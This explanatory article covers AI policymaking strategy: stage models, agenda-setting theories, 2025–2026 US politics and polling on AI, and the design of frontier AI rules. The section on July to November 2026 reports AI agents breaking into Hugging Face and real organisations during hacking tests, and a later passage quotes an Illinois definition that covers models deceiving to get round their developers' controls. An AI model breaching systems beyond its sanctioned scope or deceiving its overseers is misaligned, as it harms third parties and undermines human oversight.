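# How policy design and advocacy affect the reduction of AI risk

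## What AI policymaking strategy is and what it claims

AI policymaking strategy is the study of how governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and what this implies for people who want policy to make AI safer. It is a branch of AI governance, the field that deals with the institutions, laws and politics around AI. The related field of technical AI safety deals with how engineers build the systems. The main concern of AI policymaking strategy is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity through misuse, accident or loss of control. Perry and Uuk (2019) named the branch in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*.

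A government could require a licence to train the largest AI models. A company that planned to use more than a fixed amount of computing power for training would have to apply to a government agency, pass a safety inspection and wait for permission. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists licensing regimes among concrete proposals. The particular licence described here and what happens to it are hypothetical.

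Even if a researcher is right about a danger from AI and how to address it, a proposal to license AI models can fail to reduce the risk. It may never reach a legislature, because lawmakers have little time and nobody with influence takes it up. If a committee does consider it, the companies that would need a licence may win a higher computing threshold, an exemption for firms that inspect themselves, and a five-year delay. Each change may look reasonable alone, but the resulting act could cover no model that anyone is training. The act could also pass unchanged but without enough funding, leaving an agency with six lawyers and no engineers that approves every application. Or the agency could work well for three years, until a newly elected government repeals the act.

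### The gap in earlier work

Perry and Uuk defined AI policymaking strategy as a research field that analyses the policymaking process and its implications for policy design, advocacy, organisational strategy and AI governance as a whole. They were addressing a gap in research on AI risk, which had mostly covered what the problems were and what governments should do about them. Few authors had examined how governments come to act or what happens to a proposal during that process.

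They found this gap in the way two earlier works had divided the field. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, separated AI strategy research, the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI, from AI policy implementation, the practical work in government, lobbying, funding and communications. Jade Leung, commenting on his draft, noted that a category was missing between the two, research into which policy mechanisms could best carry out a given strategy. Flynn included her comment in an endnote.

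The other work, Dafoe's (2018) *AI Governance*, was a research agenda that divided the field into three clusters and explained them by analogy with building a city. Work on the technical landscape corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel, AI politics to dealing with the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to drawing up the master plan. An earlier draft, which Flynn quotes, had a further cluster called policy, for crafting the measures that would get the city built. The 2018 agenda leaves this cluster out, but slides from a talk by Dafoe (2019) include it again, as the translation of long-term goals into near-term policy actions.

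Perry and Uuk go further than Leung, who wanted research on the choice of mechanism, for example whether a licence or a liability rule would better restrain a reckless developer. They also wanted research on what would happen to either one in a legislature and an agency. Their example is a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for a surveillance system, itself a limited AI, that would watch the world and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Perry and Uuk ask whether a government could realistically carry out a policy based on this proposal, whether the policy would still work after passing through the legislature and the executive, and whether officials would over time use the surveillance for other purposes. They also ask what the policy's drafters could do in advance, such as writing oversight into the text.

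Perry and Uuk acknowledge that earlier work had partly addressed this gap. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had pointed to governments' lack of expertise, and Dafoe's agenda mentions the influence of public opinion and the danger that a governance scheme drifts from its mission. The gap has since narrowed somewhat. *Advanced AI Governance* treats "pathways to influence" over key actors as a separate line of research, alongside the levers those actors hold. But the same review finds more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, which is roughly the imbalance Perry and Uuk described.

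### Five stages, and two ways to measure success

To give the process a shape, Perry and Uuk borrowed a standard model from political science, which splits policymaking into five stages.

1. Agenda setting. Officials come to treat some condition as a problem for government. People must find it intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and the matter must look like government's business. Timing counts for a good deal, since proposals tend to advance in policy windows, short periods when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political climate coincide.
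2. Formulation. Officials, advisers and interest groups draft possible responses and discard most of them as unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the public.
3. Adoption. Decision-makers pass a proposal, change it or drop it. Bargaining may settle the content beforehand, so that the vote is a formality, or the dispute may run on until the vote.
4. Implementation. Agencies carry the law into effect: they write detailed rules, hire staff and apply the rules to the people or companies concerned.
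5. Evaluation. Somebody checks whether the policy reaches its targets, what it costs and what else it causes. The findings, and the political response to them, can lead to revision or to termination.

Evaluating a policy requires distinguishing its outputs from its outcomes. An output is what the policy produces, such as a dam or collected taxes, to use Perry and Uuk's examples. An outcome is the resulting change in society, such as cleaner air or lower disposable income. For the licence, outputs would include completed inspections and published safety plans, and the outcome would be fewer dangerous incidents or a smaller chance of a very large one.

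An agency can deliver every planned output without changing the outcome, for instance if inspectors check the wrong things or developers move their training runs abroad. With catastrophic risk, the outcome is also hard to observe. A decade without a catastrophe could mean that the risk was real and an excellent licensing law prevented it, or that the law was useless and the danger was small or the country lucky. Perry and Uuk contrast AI risk with noise pollution, which a government can identify and manage fairly easily, and call for research on which indicators could show that risk has fallen. They add that unclear goals make evaluation very difficult, and that officials whose careers depend on a programme may not want an accurate evaluation.

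### A weak claim and a strong one

Perry and Uuk make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that politics and administration affect which policies succeed, so people who write proposals with the policymaking process in mind will see more of them work. The strong claim is that AI governance researchers should therefore change what they study. Perry and Uuk clearly mean both, since they write that their model has "massive implications for the research field as a whole".

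They give no formula, but a little arithmetic brings out the difference. Let the value of a proposal be the reduction in risk that it would bring if it worked as written, multiplied by the chance that it gets through the process intact and stays in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict licence would cut some risk by 10 points and has a 2 per cent chance, while a duty to report safety incidents would cut it by 2 points and has a 30 per cent chance. The licence is then worth 0.2 points and the reporting duty 0.6. On the weak claim, such chances differ between proposals for political reasons. On the strong claim they differ by so much, and researchers can estimate them so far in advance, that a ranking by merit alone will often be the wrong guide to what deserves study. (The sum is too kind to both proposals, since a bill can also pass in a form that does harm.)

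The weak claim would be doubtful if proposals of equal quality fared equally well under all political conditions, or if bills generally passed through legislatures unchanged. Hardly anyone who studies government believes either, so an advocate learns little from the weak claim alone. It becomes useful once someone can say which conditions matter and by how much.

Much more could count against the strong claim. If specialists in lawmaking cannot predict better than chance which AI bills will pass, the percentages in the sum are guesses, and a researcher may as well rank by merit. The same is true if political conditions change before a research project is finished. Researchers might also take the process into account and still arrive at the same list of questions. Perry and Uuk think the list would change. They would add work on how fast governments can make new laws, because this limits any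 timetable for reducing risk. They would also add work on the order in which to attempt policies, because a modest early measure, such as an advisory body, might make later ones easier.

In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) reviewed several decades of research and concluded that a single study rarely has a strong influence on a major decision. People in policy disputes mostly use research to support their own position or attack an opponent's. Where research does change minds, it usually works by "enlightenment", in which findings accumulate over a decade or more and gradually alter officials' sense of how serious a problem is and what causes it. One of his best examples is economists' accumulated criticism of how the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines.

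This fits poorly with any version of the strong claim in which researchers tailor each paper to the next bill, but fairly well with one in which they choose topics for their likely effect on official thinking over ten years. Sabatier also found that the people who shape policy in a technical area are specialists who know when and where to intervene and who stay with the subject for years. That seems to support Perry and Uuk, at least on the point that some AI governance researchers should become such specialists.

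Flynn had argued for the opposite order, in which most concrete policy work would wait until strategy research had answered basic questions, such as whether a national AI laboratory would be a good thing, or whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser. He thought only three or perhaps four recommendations to governments were safe: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments. His reason was path dependence, meaning that a group that has lobbied for one law will find it very hard to get the opposite law passed soon afterwards.

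A reader replied under the post that delay also creates path dependence, because other groups, most of them less careful, will press for their preferred policies in the meantime, and whoever gains standing early tends to keep it. The disagreement is over whether a mistaken early law is worse than having no influence on policy, and the answer probably depends on how easily the law can be amended. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". Perry and Uuk did not dispute his caution directly, but in their scheme strategy research both influences implementation and gets new questions from it. If that is right, a field that puts off all practical work until its theory is complete will lack some of what it needs to develop that theory.

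### Objections to the stage model

Political scientists had been criticising the five-stage model for decades before Perry and Uuk took it up. Sabatier wrote in 1991 that it had "outlived its usefulness", largely because it is not a causal theory. It does not explain what moves a proposal from one stage to the next, and it yields very few predictions that evidence could refute. In the case of the licence, an analyst can use the model to note that the text changed before adoption, but not to determine whether the cause was company lobbying, the committee's membership or a badly drafted definition.

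Critics also objected that policymaking often doesn't follow the model's order of stages. Evaluations of old programmes put new items on the agenda, and officials who have to apply a vague statute end up formulating policy themselves. Another objection was that the model is top-down, focusing on a major law and its passage and drawing attention away from the local offices, agencies and interest groups that decide much of what the law comes to mean.

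Defenders of the stages model usually say that it was meant to describe the policy process, not explain it. *Assessing the Stages Model*, a college textbook chapter, makes this point about the early seven-stage version by the American political scientist Harold Lasswell. *Moving Policy Theory Forward* (Howlett, McConnell and Perl, 2016) offers a better defence, that none of the model's rivals covers the same parts of the process. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains how issues reach the agenda but was not built to explain what happens afterwards. Sabatier's own alternative, a theory of competing advocacy coalitions, explains well who fights whom and why, but it treats decisions as simply the result of that contest and gives little attention to implementation. The paper therefore proposes using the causal theories to supplement the stages. It also points out that versions from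 the 1980s added feedback, so that evaluation leads back into the agenda, which partly answers the complaint about order.

Making this defence means conceding the main criticism. An analyst can't work out from a list of stages how to pass a licensing law. The list does help an analyst remember that a law still needs an agency after the vote, and see where each causal theory does and doesn't apply. That is useful, but Perry and Uuk's strong claim requires much more.

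The journal's referees noticed the same shortfall in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. In the published reviews, one described its central section as a taxonomy without any evaluation and asked for it to be tested by independent experts or against known cases. Another could not see why Perry and Uuk had picked some references and left out others. Perry and Uuk resubmitted the paper as an essay and replied that they were starting a discussion, not presenting an empirical finding. In the published version, they call it a broad overview and name several theories they leave out, including punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly.

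An endnote limits the paper's argument to federal republics, a narrower scope than the title suggests, and most of the examples come from the United States. The paper does not examine whether any of this holds for agreements between countries, where there is no common legislature to adopt a policy and often no agency to enforce one. It also leaves open how much domestic policy can do about AI risk if the argument does not hold for such agreements.

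## How AI risk gets onto the political agenda

Two theories from American political science explain why officials take up one problem this year and ignore another for a decade, which the stage model does not. John Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains how a particular proposal gets a chance to become policy. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory deals with whole areas of policy over decades, and it fits parts of the recent history of AI policy better than Kingdon's framework does.

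### Three streams and a window

Kingdon set out his framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. They described a disorderly process in which officials often had a favourite solution long before they had a problem to attach it to. Kingdon therefore described three streams that run mostly independently.

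In the problem stream, a condition can become a problem for government through statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden event that draws public and official attention). Perry and Uuk suggest that AI governance researchers list indicators that would carry political weight, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. They also point out that the way a problem is defined limits the possible solutions. For example, a city can buy some special vans if disabled people's access to transport is defined as a transport problem, but has to refit its buses and subways if it is defined as a civil rights problem.

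The policy stream consists of proposals that committee staff, academics, agency analysts and lobbyists circulate, criticise and recombine for years. Most of the proposals that survive look workable, cost a tolerable amount and fit the values of the specialists and of the politicians who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests and turnover in government. It changes through elections and bargaining more than through argument.

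A policy entrepreneur joins the streams. This may be a senator, an aide or a lobbyist who has spent years getting colleagues used to an idea and waits for a chance, called a policy window, to attach it to something. A window can open on schedule, as when a law expires, or unpredictably, after an accident or an election. According to Kingdon, it may close because officials believe they have dealt with the matter, or because they fail once and decline to spend more effort. It may also close because the event drops out of the news, sympathetic officials leave, or nobody has a proposal ready.

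Kingdon thought that a focusing event usually has little effect alone. In his cases, it had an effect when it confirmed a worry officials already had, prompted a closer look that revealed a wider problem, or was one of several similar events.

### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones argued that a president and the leaders of Congress can handle only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the industry concerned. The book calls this arrangement a policy monopoly. It lasts as long as the policy's public image is favourable and critics have nowhere else to take their complaints. The group answers objections with small adjustments (negative feedback). If critics change the image and find another venue, such as a court or a rival committee, each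 success attracts more attention and more participants (positive feedback), and policy can then change a great deal in a few years.

Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress ran the policy, and press coverage was favorable. From the late 1960s critics took safety and environmental questions to other committees, the courts and state regulators. Coverage turned negative, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee.

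Jones and Baumgartner later tested the idea on federal budgets in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). If governments responded in proportion to many independent signals, the yearly percentage changes in spending categories should roughly follow a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. They checked this using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which equals 3 for a normal distribution. Budget changes since the late 1940s have a kurtosis far above 3. Most changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and fewer are moderate than in a normal distribution. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to friction, meaning that institutions resist a signal until the pressure is too great and then overcorrect.

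The two theories often describe the same events but differ on what follows. In Kingdon's account, a policy window is short and may pass without lasting effect if nobody has a proposal ready. Baumgartner and Jones expect a burst of attention to create new committees, agencies and interest groups, which continue to shape policy after the public has lost interest. They also expect delay to make the eventual change larger, while Kingdon makes no prediction about its size. Kingdon's theory gives advocates more reason to have a draft finished before a window opens, while Baumgartner and Jones's gives them more reason to try to change who has jurisdiction over the issue.

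Neither theory can predict when policy will change, and both are easy to fit to events afterwards. Identifying a policy window only after a law has passed, for example, does not test the theory.

### The attention of 2023 and the cooling of 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months senior government leaders were discussing AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the most capable models should require a licence. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI that October, but Congress passed no general law on advanced AI. In May 2024 the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap that left legislation to the existing committees and encouraged them to collaborate and agree on definitions of key terms.

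In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was not ready. Eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, senators were still asking each other for common definitions, an early step in writing a bill. Baumgartner and Jones would focus instead on who controlled the issue, which party leaders had taken up and then handed back to the committees.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own, which asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy*. Vice President Vance warned against restrictive rules at a summit in Paris in February. According to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay by the blogger gabsherm, the AI Safety Institute got a narrower mission during this period, and other advisory bodies went dormant or closed.

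Public concern about AI did not fall when the government's did. In December 2025, 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In January 2026 the Democratic-aligned pollster Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but no other issue had risen as much over the previous year. The government's concern therefore fell because of a shift in the politics stream, the change of president. Baumgartner and Jones observed that attention to an issue can be enthusiastic or critical, and that enthusiasm tends to produce institutions that promote an industry. AI policy in 2025 seems to fit the enthusiastic pattern.

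### July to November 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Some of the calls for restraint that followed came from inside the industry, in the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination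 between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation.

This sequence meets Kingdon's conditions for an effective focusing event quite well. The incidents came one after another and confirmed a worry that many voters already had. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that in May, before any of the incidents, nearly eight in ten registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. It is therefore hard to attribute the public's concern to the incidents, since much of it came first. Their effect on legislators is easier to see. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of the breaches, and lists bills that would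 make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking.

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, along with six more governorships. This turnover is the clearest movement in the politics stream since 2024, but it is incomplete because President Trump stays in office and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

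The first fight after the election was over which committees would have jurisdiction over AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and in November incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Baumgartner and Jones would expect those who control an issue to defend that control. If they are right, the outcome of this fight will matter for longer than any single bill. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents as they occur and inform Congress's response, but a caucus has no power to send a bill to the floor.

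Attention also shifted almost at once, when a security scandal at the chip maker Nvidia set off a push to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers circulating revised versions of four existing bills to attach to the annual defence act. Because those bills were ready and a deadline was near, November offered a better opportunity to legislate on chip exports than on model safety.

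### What the polls measured

Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports that the poll asked 79,668 voters how important each of five issues was to their vote. For "AI & data centers", 56 per cent answered crucial or major and 44 per cent minor or no factor.

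AI ranked last of the five issues. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90 per cent of voters, the cost of living for 89, the Iran war for 74 and immigration enforcement for 73. The five shares add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. Sampling error is negligible in a survey of this size. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives 0.6 points for the poll that the firm SSRS ran for several news outlets, which is probably the same one. The uncertainty comes from the question, which let respondents call every issue important and combined AI and data centres in one item.

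Other questions produce very different numbers. Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) reports a survey that asked voters to pick the five most important issues for the president and Congress to focus on. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) allowed respondents to name only one. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports separate ratings of 16 issues. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers a poll on priorities for the next Congress, and Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities* gives that poll's sample and dates.

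| Poll | What respondents could say | Sample | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, 4–8 December 2025 | Among the five most important issues | 1,000 registered voters, opt-in online panel | 7% |
| Navigator Research, 5–14 May 2026 | The single most important issue for Congress | 1,500 likely voters in contested districts | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, published 8 October 2026 | "Very important" to their vote | Registered voters | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
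| AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026 | New laws regulating AI among the highest priorities | 1,119 adults; result for registered voters | About 40% |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | 79,668 voters | 56% |

Most of the apparent steep rise within a year in the table's last column comes from differences in question wording. A trend can be measured only by asking the same question repeatedly. A later Navigator wave reportedly put AI at 21 per cent, which would be triple the December 2025 figure if the question and the length of the list stayed the same. Even then, about four in five voters would have left AI out of their top five.

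Survey respondents rank other issues above AI when they have to choose. CBS News (2026) reported that exit-poll respondents who had to pick one issue put the economy first and the state of democracy second. In an October survey of 2,028 people in NPR's *Poll* (2026), 63 per cent named prices among their top three problems, and AI was not among the other leading answers. In April, only 6 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues.

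### Electricity bills or catastrophe

Advocates of catastrophic-risk policy need evidence that voters want laws against catastrophic AI risk, not just that they care about AI. Much of the evidence suggests that they were voting about the local effects of data centres. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes complaints that the buildings are loud, lower the value of nearby houses and use up energy and water. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. In the Pew survey, 61 per cent of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8 per cent liked such leaders. The concern also predates the incidents of July. Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had resonated in the state elections of November 2025, though it had no exit poll to confirm this.

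Job loss is a weaker candidate for putting AI risk on the political agenda, because people can expect layoffs in general without voting on the issue. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. But in a Fox News survey from the fifth week of the Iran war, seven in ten voters, and six in ten of those with jobs, said learning to use AI was not important to their career. People who felt their own work was in danger would probably have answered differently.

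Some voters may oppose data centres because they object to AI itself, and the best evidence for this is in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A majority of voters think AI does more harm than good, and these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while voters who expect AI to help society were more open to one. Concerns about water and noise alone make this difference hard to explain, since a data centre uses the same amount of water whatever its neighbours think of AI. However, the causation could also run the other way, with a fight over a local site turning people against AI. Even a close link would not show that voters had catastrophe in mind, because "more harm than good" covers cheating in schools as well as loss of control.

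Legislation in November supports the local reading. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. No bill on catastrophic risk had advanced as far by the end of the month.

Still, in Kingdon's framework, the public mood can help a law pass even if voters did not want that particular law. Someone has to connect the mood to the law, and several winners of the election were already trying. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, proposes a ban on AI superintelligence and an independent safety agency. Their success probably depends on colleagues who heard from voters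 only about electricity bills. Those colleagues can easily satisfy their voters by making data centres pay for their power, and may then regard AI as dealt with. In Kingdon's framework, a policy window can close when policymakers believe they have addressed the problem.

### Proposals written before a crisis

If windows are short and unpredictable, it makes sense to write the law beforehand. gabsherm argues that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from existing proposals, relationships and reputations, and gives three American examples. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a short Treasury proposal. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The 2001 PATRIOT Act took up earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support.

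The examples don't fit this account neatly. The Treasury did have a plan months ahead, but its three-page bill dates from September 2008, and the House voted down the first full version. Within two weeks of the law's passage, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, although it had asked Congress for money to buy mortgage assets. The cyber reporting law passed 15 months after the hack was disclosed, which is rather long for a policy window. A law also passed in all three cases, but prepared bills can fail. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, senators had a bill on background checks for gun buyers within months, and it won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A more serious problem, which gabsherm concedes, is that the successful drafts all came through relationships inside government. They are therefore poor evidence of what an outside advocacy group can achieve by preparing.

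A different objection is that laws written in a crisis are poorly targeted, and that having drafts ready can make this worse. The law professor Roberta Romano made a similar argument about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared the act's main governance rules with existing research and found little reason to expect them to work. Reformers had been promoting the rules for years, and the scandals gave them a chance to get the rules passed. Other scholars have disputed her reading of the research, but the process she describes matches Kingdon's, in which advocates have a solution before the problem appears and nobody checks whether the two fit because time is short.

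This is a good argument against keeping one favourite bill ready for any occasion, but a less persuasive one against preparing at all. Legislators under pressure will pass something, and without a careful draft they will use a careless one or one written by the companies concerned. Advocates can reduce the mismatch by preparing for several kinds of incident and publishing early enough for critics to find the faults. Some of these preparations are already in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, which includes proposals for an early warning system for AI-powered threats and for legal protection of researchers who look for flaws in AI models.

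The July attack provides a partial test because Representative Jay Obernolte had already introduced a relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's own test, so duties that begin when a model goes on sale would have come too late. The suspension power might not have applied, since a break-in at one company would probably not count as an imminent catastrophe. The reporting requirement would have been the useful part, and Representative Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill to expand it.

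## How the design of a policy shapes its politics and its effect

The content of a policy affects who opposes it as well as how much risk it removes. For example, AI companies have much more reason to oppose a power to suspend their models than a duty to report incidents, even when both are in the same bill. Perry and Uuk use two classifications to think about these effects.

### Types of policy and types of political fight

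Perry and Uuk sort AI risk policies into direct, indirect and relevant ones, adapting a 2016 classification of existing AI policies by Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson. A direct policy explicitly governs AI in order to reduce risk, for example through rules for its development or a treaty between states. An indirect policy affects AI without governing it, or deals with its consequences for society. For example, stronger privacy law would slow AI development by reducing the data available for training, and a basic income would support people whose jobs AI has replaced. A relevant policy changes neither AI nor its consequences but makes sound AI policy easier to pass, as a reform that lets a legislature act faster might.

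Indirect policies can attract supporters who have no interest in AI risk, which helps the policies pass. But these supporters have no reason to defend the parts that reduce AI risk. For example, the sponsors of a privacy bill could accept an exemption for AI training data and still consider the bill a success.

The other classification comes from the American political scientist Theodore Lowi, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that policies determine politics, whereas most people assume the reverse. He reasoned that people organise according to what they expect to gain or lose from a policy, which depends on the type of policy.

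Distributive policies spend general tax revenue on particular groups, such as through grants for AI safety research. They cause little open conflict because each taxpayer's share is tiny and legislators can trade support for one another's projects. Regulatory policies restrict or reward particular conduct. Requiring AI developers to undergo audits, for example, gives a few identifiable companies a reason to fight and to look for allies. Redistributive policies, such as a basic income funded by a tax on AI profits, move wealth between broad classes and tend to divide people into two lasting camps. Constituency policies change the organisation and rules of government. A law creating an AI safety agency, for example, interests mainly parties and officials.

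Perry and Uuk therefore predict that a basic income would become a national controversy, while the fight over AI safety standards would stay largely among regulators, experts and business. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 AI safety law, fits the prediction. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5, eight days after it was announced, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Daily Herald reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and the developer Anthropic. But California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that was just as regulatory, set off a national dispute in which Hollywood actors took sides.

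The type of a policy does not settle its politics. Many laws also mix types, and an analyst who classifies a law only after seeing the fight over it has not predicted that fight. James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, asked instead who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits, which is easier to determine. A rule for frontier AI developers puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over everyone. Wilson thought that such laws face determined opponents and weak support, and that they pass when a policy entrepreneur rouses the public, often after a scandal. If he was right, the politics of a rule depend heavily on details that its drafters can change, such as how many companies it covers and how much it costs each of them.

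### The parts of a frontier AI rule

The drafter of a policy has to decide who has a duty, what the duty is, what triggers it, who checks compliance, what happens to violators, and how the rule changes over time.

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, lists seven groups that a law could target, from chip designers through cloud providers and model developers to end users. Chip designers are few and easy to monitor, which makes enforcement cheap, but a limit on chips restricts medical research as much as weapons development. Rules for users can be far more precise, but enforcing them requires monitoring far more people. Frontier developers are also few, and a rule that covers only them gives most of the industry little reason to oppose it. The developers it covers may still be formidable opponents, because concentrated industries are especially good at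 lobbying, as the legal scholar Tim Wu has argued.

The trigger determines how early a duty begins. A duty that starts before training can prevent harm during a company's own tests, but it delays work that may never reach a customer, and developers will resist it more than one that starts at release. A duty that starts with an incident imposes almost no burden until something goes wrong, and its value depends on what counts as an incident. Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model's use of deception to get round its developer's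 controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face had no known casualties, so probably only the clause on deception could have applied to it.

Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a large company, and it reduces risk only if somebody outside reads the plan and can respond. Incident reports give officials information they would otherwise lack, but they bring the company some embarrassment and legal exposure. An audit is a greater burden because outsiders need access to staff and confidential records, but it can reveal a gap between what a company promised and what it did. A licence lets a government stop a dangerous model in advance, which matters most when the harm would be fast or irreversible. Licensing also makes official delay a problem for the company, which must wait for approval but could carry on while an agency read an incident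 report. Established firms can bear the wait more easily than newcomers, so licensing may concentrate the market, and newcomers have good reason to oppose it.

When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. About half the plants went on hiring their own pollution auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Unlike smoke readings, most claims about AI safety can't be rechecked by just anyone, so the effect might be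 smaller for AI audits, or the arrangement harder to run.

Checks by a government agency avoid the problem of payment, but they need expert staff, and companies dislike showing officials their trade secrets. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation instead, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The industry would presumably supply much of the expertise. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it.

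*Mapping AI Policy* stresses that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million, for a repeated violation. That is 0.015 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be $300,000, less than most serious safety measures cost. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $600 million for the same company. Fines that large give every covered company a strong reason to fight a bill that includes them. Better detection may provoke less opposition, but it requires funding for inspectors.

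The last choice is how the rule can be changed. Only a new vote can change a number in a statute, so companies can plan around it. An agency that can revise the rule has a better chance of keeping it aimed at the actual danger. But companies then have a reason to oppose the bill, because they don't know what they are agreeing to, and they may have to pay for compliance twice. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds, while California's frontier law, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment.

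The US Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of major importance, and in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses both changes. If drafters want a federal agency to be able to move a threshold, it is safer to write that power into the statute explicitly.

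### Which developers an audit duty covers

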